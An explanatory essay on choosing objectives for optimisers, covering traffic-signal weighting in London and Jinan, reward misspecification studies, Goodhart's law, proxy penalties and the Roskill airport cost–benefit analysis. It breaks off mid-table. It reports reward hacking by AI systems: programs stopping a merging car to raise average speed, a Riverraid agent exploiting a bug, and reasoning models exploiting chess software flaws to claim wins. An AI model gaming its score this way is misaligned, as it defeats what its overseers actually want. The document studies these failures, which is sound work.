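| Score with the second weights | 0.3331 | **0.3387** | 0.3351 |

The measures and the scoring formula come from *EvoSignal*. The best result in each row is in bold. Changing the weights reverses the ranking of the first two programs, although the traffic, programs and measurements stay the same.

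The difference is visible in the code. Both programs give extra priority to a stream of traffic they have not served for a while. In the first program, this bonus keeps growing with the time since the stream's last turn and the number of vehicles waiting, but in the second it is capped at eight points. A driver on a quiet side street might notice that cap, though the experiment did not isolate the effect of any single rule.

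The scales in the formula also act as weights. If the scale for waiting time were 500 seconds instead of 50, the first set of weights would give the first program 0.5006 and the second 0.5017, so the second would win. Someone who saw only the weights of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 would not see this tenfold change. In a plain weighted sum, if an engineer records waiting in minutes instead of seconds and leaves the weight alone, waiting counts for a sixtieth of what it did before.

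A common precaution is to rescale every measure so that the best option under comparison gets 0 and the worst gets 1. The weights then depend on which options are compared. Suppose an engineer rescales travel time and waiting time, adds them, and chooses the option with the lowest total. The candidates are the first two programs and MPLight, a learned controller with a travel time of 307.82 seconds and a waiting time of 97.88 seconds in the same test. The first program totals 0.164 and the second 0.121, so the engineer chooses the second.

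Suppose the engineer also includes a controller that picks its signals at random, with 597.62 seconds of travel time and 99.46 of waiting. Nobody would install it, but including it changes the result. It stretches the travel-time scale so far that the second program's advantage of almost six seconds nearly disappears. The totals become 0.018 for the first program and 0.118 for the second, so the first now wins.

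### Compromises that no weight selects

In the Jinan test, the Hangzhou program is a compromise between the other two. It has less waiting than the second program and shorter journeys than the first, so it is on the Pareto frontier of the three. But like the version of Plan B that delayed vehicles by 9 seconds, it would not win with any set of weights.

The reason can be seen on a graph with travel time on the horizontal axis and waiting time on the vertical axis, where each program is a point. All points with the same weighted total lie on a straight line, and the weights set its slope. The program with the lowest total is the last point the line touches as it moves towards the corner where both times are low. If the frontier curves towards that corner, each point on it has the lowest total for some set of weights. If it bends away from the corner, the lowest total is always at one end of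 the bend, whatever the weights.

The same argument works with any number of measures. An imaginary mixture of 60 per cent of each figure for the second program and 40 per cent of each figure for the first has a travel time of 274.2 seconds, 158.6 vehicles queueing and 38.9 seconds of waiting. These are all lower than the Hangzhou program's figures, so the mixture's weighted total is lower too, whatever the weights. That total is an average of the two real programs' totals, so at least one of them must be as low or lower. The researchers' score is not a plain weighted sum, but the argument still applies once each measure has been put through the formula.

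A city could run the second program on six days out of ten and the first on the other four. Over time it would get the mixture's averages, so it would not need the Hangzhou program. Where a city can alternate like this, the gap in the frontier may not matter.

A junction cannot alternate between two layouts of kerbs and islands. *Notting Hill Gate TRANSYT Modelling* (Nakamura, 2013) describes how consultants used TRANSYT to model the junctions at Notting Hill Gate in London. The options included straight crossings, which pedestrians cross in one go, and staggered crossings, which they cross in two stages. If an intermediate design lay on a non-convex part of the frontier, a search by weighted sums would never find it.

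Limits can reach such compromises. *Multi-objective signal control of urban junctions* (2008) applied this idea in simulation to the junction of Marylebone Road and Baker Street in London, where many vehicles and many pedestrians compete for time. The study calls signal priorities "ultimately a political decision". Its method asks the engineer for two thresholds on each objective, one for a result that is fully acceptable and one for a result that is unacceptable. An option can also be partly acceptable. In the simplest version, the degree of acceptability is

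μⱼ = (Uⱼ − fⱼ)/(Uⱼ − Aⱼ),

where fⱼ is the result on objective j, Aⱼ is the acceptable level and Uⱼ the unacceptable one. Results better than Aⱼ get 1 and results worse than Uⱼ get 0. The method then looks for the option whose least satisfied objective is as satisfied as possible.

Suppose that a travel time of 272 seconds is acceptable in Jinan and 277 is not, and that a wait of 38 seconds is acceptable and 42 is not. The Hangzhou program, a compromise between the other two, then gets 0.50 for travel time and 0.42 for waiting, so its overall result is 0.42, the highest of the three. The first program gets 0 because its journeys are too long, and the second gets less than 0.01 because its waits are barely below the limit.

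The thresholds are value judgements too, but councillors may find them easier to debate than weights. A councillor can form an opinion on whether a pedestrian should ever have to wait 80 seconds to cross, but would probably struggle to say whether a second of a pedestrian's delay should count 1.3 or 1.8 times as much as a driver's.

### Total, equal or sufficient

Planners must also choose how delay should be shared. Minimising the sum of delays is a utilitarian standard, under which a hundred people who each wait one second longer count the same as one person who waits a hundred seconds longer. Under an egalitarian standard, the aim is to equalise waits or to shorten the longest. Under a sufficientarian standard, the aim is to keep every wait within a tolerable limit, and differences below that limit do not matter.

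These standards lead to different timings at the worked junction. A utilitarian who weighted everyone's seconds equally would choose Plan A from the three plans. An egalitarian who wanted drivers and pedestrians to wait equally long on average would go beyond Plan C, to about 35 seconds of walking time, where both groups wait about 16.8 seconds. That timing adds roughly 4,700 person-seconds of delay an hour compared with Plan A.

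The sufficientarian answer depends on the limit. The longest wait for a pedestrian is 80 seconds under Plan A, 70 under Plan B and 60 under Plan C. If the limit is 80 seconds, all three plans pass and the engineer can choose A for its lowest total. A limit of 70 rules out A, and B has the lower total of the two remaining plans. A limit of 60 leaves only C.

Each standard has a weakness. A utilitarian controller might leave one car on a side street for many minutes because the main road is always busier. Strict equality can make most people wait longer so that the two averages match, and an egalitarian would have to accept a timing that delayed everybody if it delayed them equally. A limit gives the engineer no reason to help somebody who waits one second less than the limit every day. Many controllers therefore combine the standards, as SCOOT does when it minimises queues subject to minimum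 green times, but then somebody must also choose how much each standard should count.

### Aims that change during the day

Even a well-chosen set of weights may suit only part of the day. Payra, Jagadish and colleagues (2026), in *SIGMA*, object that most reinforcement-learning controllers have objectives that are fixed during training. An approaching ambulance, an accident or a public event may change what the operators want within minutes. If the controller cannot adapt, someone has to redesign the reward function or add a special rule. *EvoSignal* has the same limitation, because its weights guide how a program is written but have no effect on the finished program.

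SIGMA lets an operator type an instruction in ordinary language. A language model translates it into a priority vector, a list of numbers for the current importance of each aim, which a separate learned controller uses when choosing signals. The aims are throughput, fairness between the approaches to the junction, stable signals, predictable changes of lights, and priority for emergency vehicles. Fairness depends on the longest wait on each approach. In simulations of four junctions based on Kolkata, Payra and colleagues report shorter waits and queues than with fixed-time signals, signals that respond to detectors, and a standard learning controller.

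This is a sensible remedy when the objective is known but unstated. The operator knows that the ambulance should go first and can quickly say so in a sentence. The remedy is less helpful with an instruction such as "be fairer to the side street", which does not specify how much delay on the main road would be acceptable. The model must still produce a number, and an operator who did not have one in mind could easily accept it. The controller would then apply a value judgement that nobody had made deliberately. None of the five aims covers pedestrians' delay separately, so the designers still fix that part of the objective.

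Chan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Multi-Step Adaptive Traffic Control (MOMSATC)*, propose a controller for several objectives that gives pedestrians priority. A city that did not want to prioritise pedestrians would need a different controller, or at least different settings.

### What London asks of FUSION

London is replacing SCOOT partly because of what it optimises. Although engineers had added features that favour late buses and give more green time to cyclists and pedestrians at busy places, TfL described the system in 2018 as "struggling to optimise effectively for everyone".

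Its successor, FUSION, comes from TfL and Yunex Traffic, a signal company. Shaffi and Rudolph presented the new approach in *Real Time Optimiser* on behalf of TfL and Siemens Mobility, which then held the contract. They described a change from minimising vehicle delay and stops to meeting the needs of all road users. The optimiser still adjusts split, cycle and offset, as SCOOT does, but it simulates many more possible changes and compares them using policy-based targets and performance indicators. Andy Hamilton, Yunex's product lead, told Stone that traffic managers can steer the system towards "the policy that you care about", such as walking and cycling or bus priority.

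The early street trials showed how hard it is to write down such an objective. The developers considered the degree of saturation outdated and centred on vehicles, so they used performance indicators instead. At the test sites, this lengthened the signal cycles in light traffic, when long cycles are least useful. The team then dropped the indicators and looked at underused green time. This is a good practical measure because unused green time can be reassigned while taking almost nothing from anyone, but it does not determine who should receive that time.

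TfL's *London on the move* (2026), a plan for the street network up to 2030, aims for FUSION at 500 sites by the end of the 2025/26 financial year and 4,350 by the end of 2030/31. The plan forecasts a 5 to 14 per cent improvement in journey times, whereas TfL's press release forecasts up to 14 per cent less delay and £1 billion in benefits from shorter journeys.

Those are different claims, since delay is only part of a journey. In the Glasgow trial of SCOOT, a 6 per cent cut in travel time was equivalent to about 12 per cent less delay. By that ratio, a 14 per cent cut in journey times would mean about 28 per cent less delay. Intertraffic reports that journey times fell by 3 to 14 per cent in a Hampshire trial, which gives the larger claim some support, but the figures come from the manufacturer.

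The £1 billion forecast seems to predate the street trials. London Road Safety Council's *New system will ‘revolutionise’ London’s traffic management* reported the same sum in 2018, when TfL awarded the contract, as the benefit by 2036 of reducing delays for all road users. The forecast is also hard to reconcile with the 14 per cent figure. TfL puts the cost of congestion in London at £3.9 billion a year, so removing 14 per cent of it would save about £550 million a year, or more than £1 billion in two years. Either 14 per cent is a best case for some places, or the two forecasts measure different things.

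Both forecasts estimate time saved, but neither shows whether the saving would go to people on buses, on foot or in cars, which is the central question for a system meant to follow policy. FUSION could deliver the full £1 billion while doing little to help London reach its target of 80 per cent of journeys being made on foot, by cycle or by public transport by 2041. TfL would have to publish the change in delay for each group before anyone could judge FUSION by its stated purpose.

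### Who sets the weights

Engineers can answer most of these difficulties well by building a controller with adjustable weights or thresholds that an elected body can set. They then do not have to claim to know what a second of a pedestrian's delay is worth, and if voters object to the settings, the next council can change them. This respects the difference between an unknown condition and an unknown objective, and it is much better than a controller with one engineer's preferences fixed in the code.

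London's elected mayor has a transport strategy with explicit aims, but they don't specify how much weight each road user's delay should get at a junction. The 2026 plan applies the aims area by area. TfL will prioritise walking, cycling and buses in central London. In inner London it wants to make room for more cycle routes and protect buses from roadworks, and in outer London it also wants to maintain reliable routes for freight. Prioritising buses could mean giving a bus two seconds or twenty, and that choice affects how long drivers and pedestrians at the junction wait.

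TfL's staff have to fill that gap. They review the timings of 1,300 signals a year, too many for an elected assembly to discuss one by one. TfL operates more than 6,000 sets of signals across London, but the boroughs, which have their own elected councils, are responsible for 95 per cent of the roads, so a borough and the mayor may disagree about the same crossing.

Technical staff can set a weight without calling it one, as at Notting Hill Gate. The staggered crossings there were a fallback, in case straight ones reduced the junction's capacity and caused "significant traffic queues and delays". Nakamura thus treated the straight crossings, which were more convenient for pedestrians, as the first choice, provided that they did not delay traffic too much. Whoever interpreted "significant" would decide how much vehicle delay a pedestrian's convenience was worth, and would probably have regarded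 this as a modelling question.

Attempts to involve elected authorities more directly have had some success. A European project on signal timings in Porto, Thessaloniki and York began by agreeing measurable targets with the city authorities. The engineers then designed the signal plans, tried them on the streets and assessed how well they met the targets. The researchers' paper, *Traffic Signal Settings for Diverse Policy Goals*, supports this order but says it would have been better to allow the targets to be revisited later, because events do not follow the plan. Politicians may not know whether they agree with a target until they have seen its effects on a street.

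Toivio et al. (2020), in *A Multilayer optimisation framework*, observe that engineers can quantify pollution and noise as well as delay, but have no established way to turn diverse wishes into a traffic management policy. They propose a policy-based framework for signal control, which could make the engineers' part of the job clearer and easier to inspect.

An authority that chooses the weights may still not get the results it wants. In *EvoSignal* the second program put nearly all its weight on travel time and queues, and on the main Jinan test it did better than the first on both. On the busier of the two Hangzhou tests it did worse on both, with a travel time of 329.81 seconds against the first program's 327.82 and 185.67 vehicles queueing against 174.61. Its waiting time was also almost twice as long. A Hangzhou council that cared only about travel time and queues would have been better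 off with the first program, which was designed for different priorities. A search on Hangzhou's own traffic might have avoided this, and the program from the quieter Hangzhou test did improve on the second program there. But councillors would still need to see the expected delays for each group on their own streets to understand what a set of weights meant.

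## A simulated motorway merge: what happens when a proxy is optimised

Even an authority that knows what it wants may give an optimiser a measure that only resembles that goal. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) made this mistake deliberately to see how much harm it did. They defined success in four simulated tasks, then trained programs to maximise something slightly different. In their opening example, a program increased the average speed on a motorway by stopping a car.

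### The car on the slip road

The example runs in Flow, a traffic simulator in which reinforcement learning controls some of the cars. The other cars follow the Intelligent Driver Model, a widely accepted approximation of human driving. Each of these drivers tries to go as fast as possible but tends to slow down when the car in front is too close. A neural network sets the acceleration of each car controlled by reinforcement learning, using the position and speed of that car and of the cars immediately in front and behind.

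Pan and colleagues use the term "true reward" for the score that represents what the designers want. In the traffic task, it was higher when commutes were shorter and cars accelerated less. One proxy replaced commute time with the average speed of all the cars. This looks harmless, since faster traffic usually gets people home sooner.

Small networks trained on this proxy let the car on the slip road join the motorway, which slowed the other cars slightly. Larger networks stopped that car before it could merge, so the people in it never got home. The cars already on the motorway greatly outnumbered those on the slip road and no longer had to make room, so the average speed rose.

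If all 20 cars on an imaginary motorway slow to 25 metres per second for the merge, their average speed is 25. If the merging car stops and the other 19 drive at 30, the average is 19 × 30/20, or 28.5, so stopping the merging car scores better. At these speeds, stopping one car raises the average whenever there are more than six cars.

Journey times lead to a different conclusion. Suppose each car has a kilometre to drive. At 25 metres per second the journey takes 40 seconds, so the total for 20 cars is 800 seconds. At 30 metres per second it takes 33.3 seconds, so the 19 moving cars need 633 seconds between them. The total exceeds 800 seconds once the stopped car has taken more than 167 seconds, and it keeps growing while the car stands there. But the stopped car lowers the average speed by only 1.5 metres per second, however long it waits.

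A short stop could have been useful. If the car waited 60 seconds for a gap and then joined at full speed, the total would be about 727 seconds, which is better than 800. Traffic signals on real slip roads hold cars back for the same reason. But the network was optimising average speed, which improved when it stopped the car and didn't improve further when it let the car go.

### Three ways to misstate an aim

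Pan and colleagues sorted the mistakes a designer can make into three kinds. In a misweighting, the proxy contains the right aims but gives them the wrong relative importance. For example, a designer who cares about commute time and carbon emissions might penalise acceleration too little.

In an ontological error, the proxy uses a different quantity to capture the same idea. Congestion could mean long commutes or low speeds, and replacing commute time with speed in the objective led to the stopped car.

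An error of scope means measuring the right thing over too small an area or too short a time. If a city monitors speeds only on its highways, it may push the congestion onto local streets. In the 20-car example, if the city measured speeds only near the merge and the stopped car stood just outside that stretch, the recorded average would be 30, and the stopped car would not lower the score.

The team built nine proxies and trained networks of different sizes on each. The tasks were driving, managing a COVID-19 outbreak, giving insulin to a simulated patient with diabetes, and playing Riverraid, an Atari game in which a plane flies along a river shooting at enemies.

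| Task | Change in the proxy | Kind of error | Did the true reward fall? | Was there a sudden shift? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for acceleration | Misweighting | No | No |
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for changing lanes | Misweighting | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Average speed replaces commute time | Ontological | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed counts only near the merge | Scope | Yes | Yes |
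| COVID-19 | Too small a penalty for illness | Misweighting | No | No |
| COVID-19 | Political cost left out | Ontological | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Too little weight on smooth movement | Misweighting | No | No |
| Riverraid | Penalty for shooting added | Ontological | No | No |
| Diabetes | Health risk replaces cost | Ontological | Yes | No |

Five of the nine proxies lowered the true reward as the networks grew. Only one of the four misweightings did so, compared with three of the four ontological errors. Nine cases are too few to show that misweighting is safer, and the harm must depend on how wrong the weight is. But a network is still penalised for acceleration when the weight is too low, whereas rewarding average speed gives it almost no penalty for leaving a car stranded.

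A strange proxy can also work well. In Riverraid, the team rewarded the plane for surviving as long as possible while shooting as little as possible, and treated the ordinary game score as the true reward. Larger networks shot less, but they flew better, survived longer and collected more points for passing checkpoints. Some networks, however, found a bug that held the plane still at the start of the level, where it could survive without playing.

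### Larger networks and sudden shifts

In four of the five harmful cases, the true reward dropped sharply at a particular network size. Pan and colleagues call these drops phase transitions, after changes such as water freezing. At the merge, the drop came when the networks switched from letting the car join to stopping it. A designer who had tested only the smaller networks would have seen good results and little warning of the change.

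The team varied the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network, by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the task. They also tried other ways of making a program more capable. Finer control of the cars' acceleration left the proxy reward roughly constant but lowered the true reward. More COVID-19 testing gave the program better information but slightly lowered the true reward. In Riverraid, one proxy gave too little weight to smooth movement. Longer training on it first raised the true reward and then lowered it, although larger networks had done no harm with the same proxy.

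The networks were tiny, so the measurements are now mainly of historical interest. The team's trusted safe reference for the average-speed task had a single hidden layer of four units. But the mechanism does not depend on size in itself. A program has to be able to discover the trick and carry it out, and both become easier with more capacity.

Pan and colleagues also tested whether three automatic detectors could identify the bad programs without access to the true reward. The detectors compared each program's actions with those of a trusted one. On the average-speed merge, they ranked a bad program as more suspicious than a good one 53, 55 and 71 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50. Each fell below 60 per cent on at least one task, so a designer could not have relied on any of them.

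### A number for political cost

The COVID-19 task raises a harder question, because its true reward includes a cost that nobody can read off a simulator. The simulator came from Kompella, Capobianco and colleagues (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning for Optimization of COVID-19 Mitigation Policies*. In their experiments, a town of 1,000 people has hospital capacity for 10 critical patients. Each simulated day the government sees test results and hospital numbers, and may tighten or relax its restrictions by one stage. The stages run from 0 to 4. The original reward for each day was

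r = −0.4 × max((n − 10)/10, 0) − 0.1 × (stage/4)^1.5,

where n is the number of critical patients. A small further penalty discouraged frequent changes of stage.

The weights give a day at the strictest stage a penalty of 0.1, the same as a day with 2.5 patients more than the hospital can take. Ten critical patients add no more penalty than none, and deaths have no separate penalty. Kompella and colleagues called the scale for the stages "arbitrary" and expected real policymakers to replace it with the actual economic costs. Better economic data would help with that, but it would not show how much income would have to be lost to justify letting a hospital become overcrowded.

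The original reward had no political term. Pan and colleagues included one in their true reward, alongside health and economic costs, but left it out of their proxy. The larger network tightened restrictions much earlier than the smaller one, and so kept both the number of patients in intensive care and the average level of restrictions low. The team counted this as a failure because restrictions imposed while hospitals still look quiet may provoke public unrest. They cited an article on the political economy of the pandemic in support, but gave no formula for the political cost and no source for its size.

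If the political cost were zero, the larger network's behaviour would be a success, and many public health officials would probably have welcomed a government that acted early. If the cost were high enough, the same behaviour would be reward hacking, which means scoring well on the proxy but doing badly on what was wanted.

Political cost also combines two questions. The first is how much unrest early restrictions would cause. This is an unknown condition, which surveys or the experience of other cities could help to predict. The second is how much illness a government should accept to avoid that unrest, which is a value judgement. Some people would say that a democratic government must take public consent seriously even when the public is wrong about the risk, and others that it should never let people die to protect its popularity.

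More recent work has taken more care over where the numbers come from. *On a Reinforcement Learning Methodology for Epidemic Control, with application to COVID-19* (2025) bases its reward on simulations and discussions with experts, and includes a social and economic cost that depends on how many days in a row the restrictions have lasted. This is a better way to set the numbers, since experts know more than programmers about what a long lockdown does to people, but experts have no special authority to decide how much those effects should count against a full hospital.

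### What happens to an aim left out of the score

Leaving out political cost is one case of a more general mistake. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves when such an omission must eventually do harm. The theorem concerns a person who cares about L attributes of the world and a robot whose score includes only J of them (J < L).

The model makes several assumptions:

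- The person's utility, the measure of how good the world is for them, rises whenever any attribute rises.
- The attributes compete for limited resources, so the robot can always gain a little of one by giving up some of another.
- Each attribute has a lowest possible value, its floor.
- The robot's score rises with every attribute it includes, and the robot keeps improving the score until it reaches the highest possible value or grows without limit.

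The first result is that if the robot settles on a final state, every attribute omitted from its score is at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the robot could reduce it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute in its score, so the state would not be final. The same happens in the worked junction example when an engineer counts only vehicles, where only the 10-second minimum stops the walking time from falling further.

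This need not be a disaster, and some optimisation of an incomplete score may help. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Utility is the sum of these four values, whose squares can add up to at most 100.

Suppose the site starts with values of 1, 5, 5 and 7, in that order, and a utility of 18. The robot's score is the sum of revenue and engagement quality, which starts at 6. If the robot first moves to 5, 5, 5 and 5, its score rises to 10 and utility rises to 20, the highest possible. But the robot can still raise its score by taking resources from diversity and well-being. If those values can fall to zero, it ends with about 7.1 each for revenue and engagement quality and nothing for the other two. The score and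 the utility are then both about 14.1, so utility is lower than at the start.

The second theorem describes when the damage can be as large as anyone cares to name. The condition is that, for every level of utility u, the set

{s : C(s) ≤ 0 and U(s) ≥ u}

is compact. Here s lists the values of the attributes, U(s) is the utility, and C(s) ≤ 0 means that the available resources allow that combination. In this setting, compact means that no attribute can rise or fall without limit while utility stays at u or above. If the condition holds, then for any incomplete score and any level u, a low enough floor for even one omitted attribute guarantees that full optimisation takes utility down to u or below. If it fails, there is some incomplete score that the robot can maximise without this happening.

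The condition excludes, for example, a case in which two attributes can add up to at most 10 and the person's utility is their sum. A robot that maximises the first attribute can trade away the second forever at a rate of one to one, and utility can stay at 10 throughout. The harm occurs only if the exchanges become worse for the person as they continue. This is often realistic, because people usually mind losing the last of something more than losing a little when they have plenty.

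The assumption that aims always compete is more doubtful. If crashes block a road, preventing them helps a program maximise traffic flow, even if its score doesn't measure safety. The paper's referees also raised doubts, and one concern was whether its theoretical results applied to current real-world settings, according to the *Meta Review* (2020), a summary of their reports for NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference that accepted the paper.

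The merge is not quite an example of the theorem, because the average speed includes every car, even the one on the slip road. The proxy failed because it gave too little weight to the difference between a slow car and a stationary one. Checking that every group appears in the score is a useful precaution, but it would not have prevented the car from being stranded. One of the remedies Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose is to let the person change the robot's score as the results come in.

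### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart described a similar problem in British monetary policy. People now usually summarise Goodhart's law as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". The law is a warning rather than a theorem, and it does not specify how bad the measure becomes.

*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) draws on recent mathematical work that distinguishes several outcomes of optimising a proxy. Let G be what the designers want, M the proxy, and ξ = M − G the error in the proxy. The outcome depends largely on whether G or ξ is more likely to take extreme values. If G is, a very high score usually indicates a very good option, and optimising the proxy continues to help (benign Goodhart). As extreme errors become more common, a very high score increasingly indicates a large error, and further optimisation becomes useless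 (weak Goodhart) or makes things worse (strong Goodhart).

Suppose an engineer tests signal plans in a simulator and picks the one that appears to save drivers the most time. Each plan really saves between 0 and 10 seconds, but one in a thousand triggers a bug that adds 50 seconds to the apparent saving. If the engineer tests 10 plans, there is only about a 1 per cent chance that the winner triggers the bug. With 10,000 plans, it is almost certain. If the bug is unrelated to a plan's quality, the winner is the best of the ten or so plans that trigger it, so testing 10,000 plans works only about as well as testing 10. If the bug affects only the worst plans, such as those that trap cars on a side street where the simulator stops counting them, testing 10,000 plans leads to a worse choice than testing 10.

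Maier and colleagues argue that designers cannot predict which outcome they will get, because they cannot write down G and so cannot measure ξ. They conclude that strong Goodhart is a plausible default for general-purpose AI, and that developers need a limit on optimisation. A developer might stop training early or use a smaller model. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) lists Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's paper among several works that discuss such limits.

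The first part of the argument is convincing, but the second is weaker, because uncertainty about the outcome does not make the worst one likely, and the mathematical results cover only particular families of distributions. Four of Pan and colleagues' nine proxies did no harm as the networks grew. However, their smaller networks often served the true goal better, which supports the idea of limiting optimisation where the proxy is suspect.

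Evidence also comes from systems much more capable than Pan and colleagues' small networks. Maier and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which researchers told AI models to win against a chess engine. Some were reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1, which work through a problem in steps before they answer. Once these models had inferred that they could not beat the engine by legal play, they often exploited flaws in the chess software to register a win.

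This shows that the problem did not disappear as AI models became better at understanding instructions. Whether stronger models exploit scores more often is a separate question. A stronger model is better at finding flaws in the software, but a model that could beat the chess engine fairly would have less need to exploit them. The answer probably depends on whether doing the task as intended gets easier faster than exploiting the score.

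### Staying close to familiar behaviour

Designers who cannot perfect the proxy can try to limit the program to behaviour for which the proxy works. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) starts from the observation that designers choose a proxy with some ordinary behaviour in mind. Among human drivers, higher average speeds go with shorter commutes, because drivers rarely stop on a slip road and stay there.

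Their definition of reward hacking therefore starts with a base policy, an existing way of behaving such as ordinary human driving. A measure counts as a proxy if it has a positive correlation, r, with the true reward in the situations that arise under the base policy. Reward hacking occurs when a program optimised for the proxy achieves a lower true reward than the base policy. The definition excludes measures that were never sensible, and mediocre programs that still do at least as well as the base policy.

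A proxy can correlate well with the true reward and still fail once the program changes its behaviour. Pan and colleagues found that most of their proxies had a strong positive correlation with the true reward, including some that led to reward hacking. For average speed at the merge, they measured a negative correlation, while Laidlaw and colleagues measured a positive one. Pan and colleagues looked at the behaviour of networks in training, whereas Laidlaw and colleagues looked at an imitation of human driving.

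Laidlaw and colleagues' remedy is to subtract a penalty from the proxy score when the program strays from the base policy. The program maximises

(proxy reward) − λ√χ².

The chi-squared divergence, χ², compares how often each situation and action occurs under the program and under the base policy. It rises steeply when the program spends a lot of time in situations that used to be rare. If cars stand on the slip road 1 per cent of the time under human driving and 10 per cent under the program, and nothing else differs, χ² is about 0.8. If they stand there 50 per cent of the time under the program, it is about 24.

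The penalty comes from a theorem. Measured in standard deviations under the base policy, the improvement in the true reward is at least

(1/r) × (improvement in the proxy − √((1 − r²)χ²)).

With a correlation of 0.8, a program with a χ² of 0.8 is sure to improve the true reward if it improves the proxy by more than about 0.54 standard deviations. With a χ² of 24, the improvement would have to exceed about 2.9 standard deviations. The theorem also suggests setting λ to the standard deviation of the proxy reward multiplied by √(1 − r²).

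The team tested this on the merge, with commute time alone as the true reward.

| Method | True reward, in thousands (higher is better) |
|---|---|
| Imitation of human driving (base policy) | −2.28 |
| Average speed, no penalty | −57.38 |
| Average speed, penalty for unusual actions | −1.29 |
| Average speed, penalty for unusual situations and actions | −1.15 |
| Training on the true reward | −0.93 |

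The figures are Laidlaw and colleagues' medians over five runs, using the best penalty strength for each method. Optimising average speed alone produced results about 25 times worse than human driving. Training on the same faulty proxy with the full penalty achieved 84 per cent of the improvement that training on the true reward would have brought. A simpler penalty that compares only the choice of actions did almost as well here, but brought no improvement in the diabetes task.

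The result depends heavily on the strength of the penalty. At a quarter of the best strength, it was −54.35, almost as bad as with no penalty. The researchers could identify the best strength because they could calculate the true reward, which a real designer cannot do. But a designer can err towards a stronger penalty by setting λ to the full standard deviation of the proxy, since √(1 − r²) is never more than 1. At the merge this gave −1.85, still better than human driving.

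A program that must stay close to familiar behaviour cannot improve on it much when a good solution would look very different. In the COVID-19 task, the base policy imitated a mixture of hand-written strategies and ones that governments had used, and the best penalty achieved only about a fifth of the possible improvement. The method also favours people who are content with the existing arrangement. A pedestrian who thinks that traffic signals have always served people on foot badly would gain little from a controller that must stay close to the old timings.

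### Whose reward is the true one

In all these experiments, the researchers must know the true reward to be able to say that a program has done badly. The experiments are therefore good models of an objective that someone has stated badly. That is a fair description of the merge, because hardly anyone would defend leaving a car on a slip road for ever.

The diabetes task is less clear. Pan and colleagues took the point of view of a patient with little money, so their true reward was the expected cost of treatment, and their proxy was health risk. Larger networks reduced the risk but gave more insulin, which cost more than it saved in hospital visits. The team priced an emergency visit at $1,350 and a unit of insulin at $0.32, so preventing one visit would pay for about 4,200 units. Laidlaw and colleagues used the same simulator with the patient's health as the true reward and a proxy that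 prioritised the cost of insulin. A program that spent more to keep the patient healthier could therefore count as a failure in one paper and a success in the other.

Even a carefully chosen true reward may be only a better proxy. Laidlaw and colleagues also trained a chatbot on a reward model, a program that predicts which answers people will prefer. They used a small reward model as the proxy and a larger one as the true reward. They did not train the chatbot on the larger model for comparison, because they found that a chatbot could exploit it too with enough optimisation.

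When an objective is contested, the people affected do not agree on the true reward. Suppose the worked junction runs Plan B, and a program that gives pedestrians and vehicle occupants equal weight switches it to Plan A. The hourly total improves under the equal weighting, which the drivers accept, but worsens under the residents' weighting, which counts pedestrians' time double. If the two scores usually worsen together in heavy traffic, the residents can say that the program meets Laidlaw and colleagues' definition of reward hacking, while the drivers can say that it did what it should. To test the program as Pan and colleagues tested theirs, a researcher would first have to choose one of the two weights as the true one.

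## The third London airport: putting every value into pounds

The drivers and residents at the junction might try to settle their dispute by asking what people would pay. If pedestrians would pay twice as much as drivers to save a second, their time could count double. Cost–benefit analysis applies this idea to every effect of a project, measuring each in money so that prices serve as the weights. It then ranks the options by their benefits minus their costs.

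In 1968 the British government appointed a commission under a High Court judge, Eustace Roskill, to establish when London would need a new four-runway airport and to recommend a site. *Review of Cass Sunstein The Cost Benefit Revolution* (Kay, 2018) calls the commission's work the most thorough cost–benefit analysis ever undertaken. The commission narrowed 78 possible sites to four. Cublington, Thurleigh and Nuthampstead were inland, and Foulness was on the Essex coast, where engineers would reclaim land from the sea.

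The Commission recommended Cublington, in Buckinghamshire, about 45 miles from the centre of London. Dasgupta and Pearce (1972), in *The Siting of London’s Third Airport*, note that only one of the Commission's seven members, the planner Colin Buchanan, dissented. The government chose Foulness instead in 1971, and its successor abandoned that plan in 1974.

### From minutes to millions

Analysts first list the effects of each option on everyone affected. For an airport, these include construction, flying time, journeys to the terminal, noise and lost farmland. They then estimate the size of each effect in each year and give it a price. Some things, such as concrete, have a market price. Analysts infer other prices from people's behaviour. If commuters regularly pay 10p extra for a train that saves them 12 minutes, they value an hour of their time at about 50p.

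The next step is discounting, which reduces the value of later costs and benefits because people generally prefer to have money sooner and can invest it in the meantime. The total for each option is its net present value,

NPV = Σₜ (Bₜ − Cₜ)/(1 + r)ᵗ,

where Bₜ and Cₜ are the benefits and costs in year t, and r is the discount rate.

Suppose one site adds 10 minutes to the journeys of 30 million passengers a year. Together they lose 5 million hours a year, which costs £5 million at £1 an hour. Over 25 years this comes to £125 million before discounting, about £70 million at a discount rate of 5 per cent and about £45 million at 10 per cent. The discount rate is therefore also a weight that sets how much people in 25 years' time count relative to people now.

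### What tipped the balance

Parliament debated the Commission's report early in 1971, and speakers examined its figures closely. Lord Silkin, a former planning minister who favoured Foulness, put the cost of the whole scheme at £5,400 million and the extra cost of Foulness at £100 million, according to Hansard (1971), the official record of debates. The extra cost was less than 2 per cent of the total. Another peer, Lord Leatherland, gave the figures for passengers' journeys to and from the airport.

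| Item | Extra cost of Foulness over Cublington |
|---|---|
| Passengers' fares and fuel | £71 million |
| Passengers' time | £96 million or £136 million |
| Everything else (by subtraction) | between −£67 million and −£107 million |
| Total | about £100 million |

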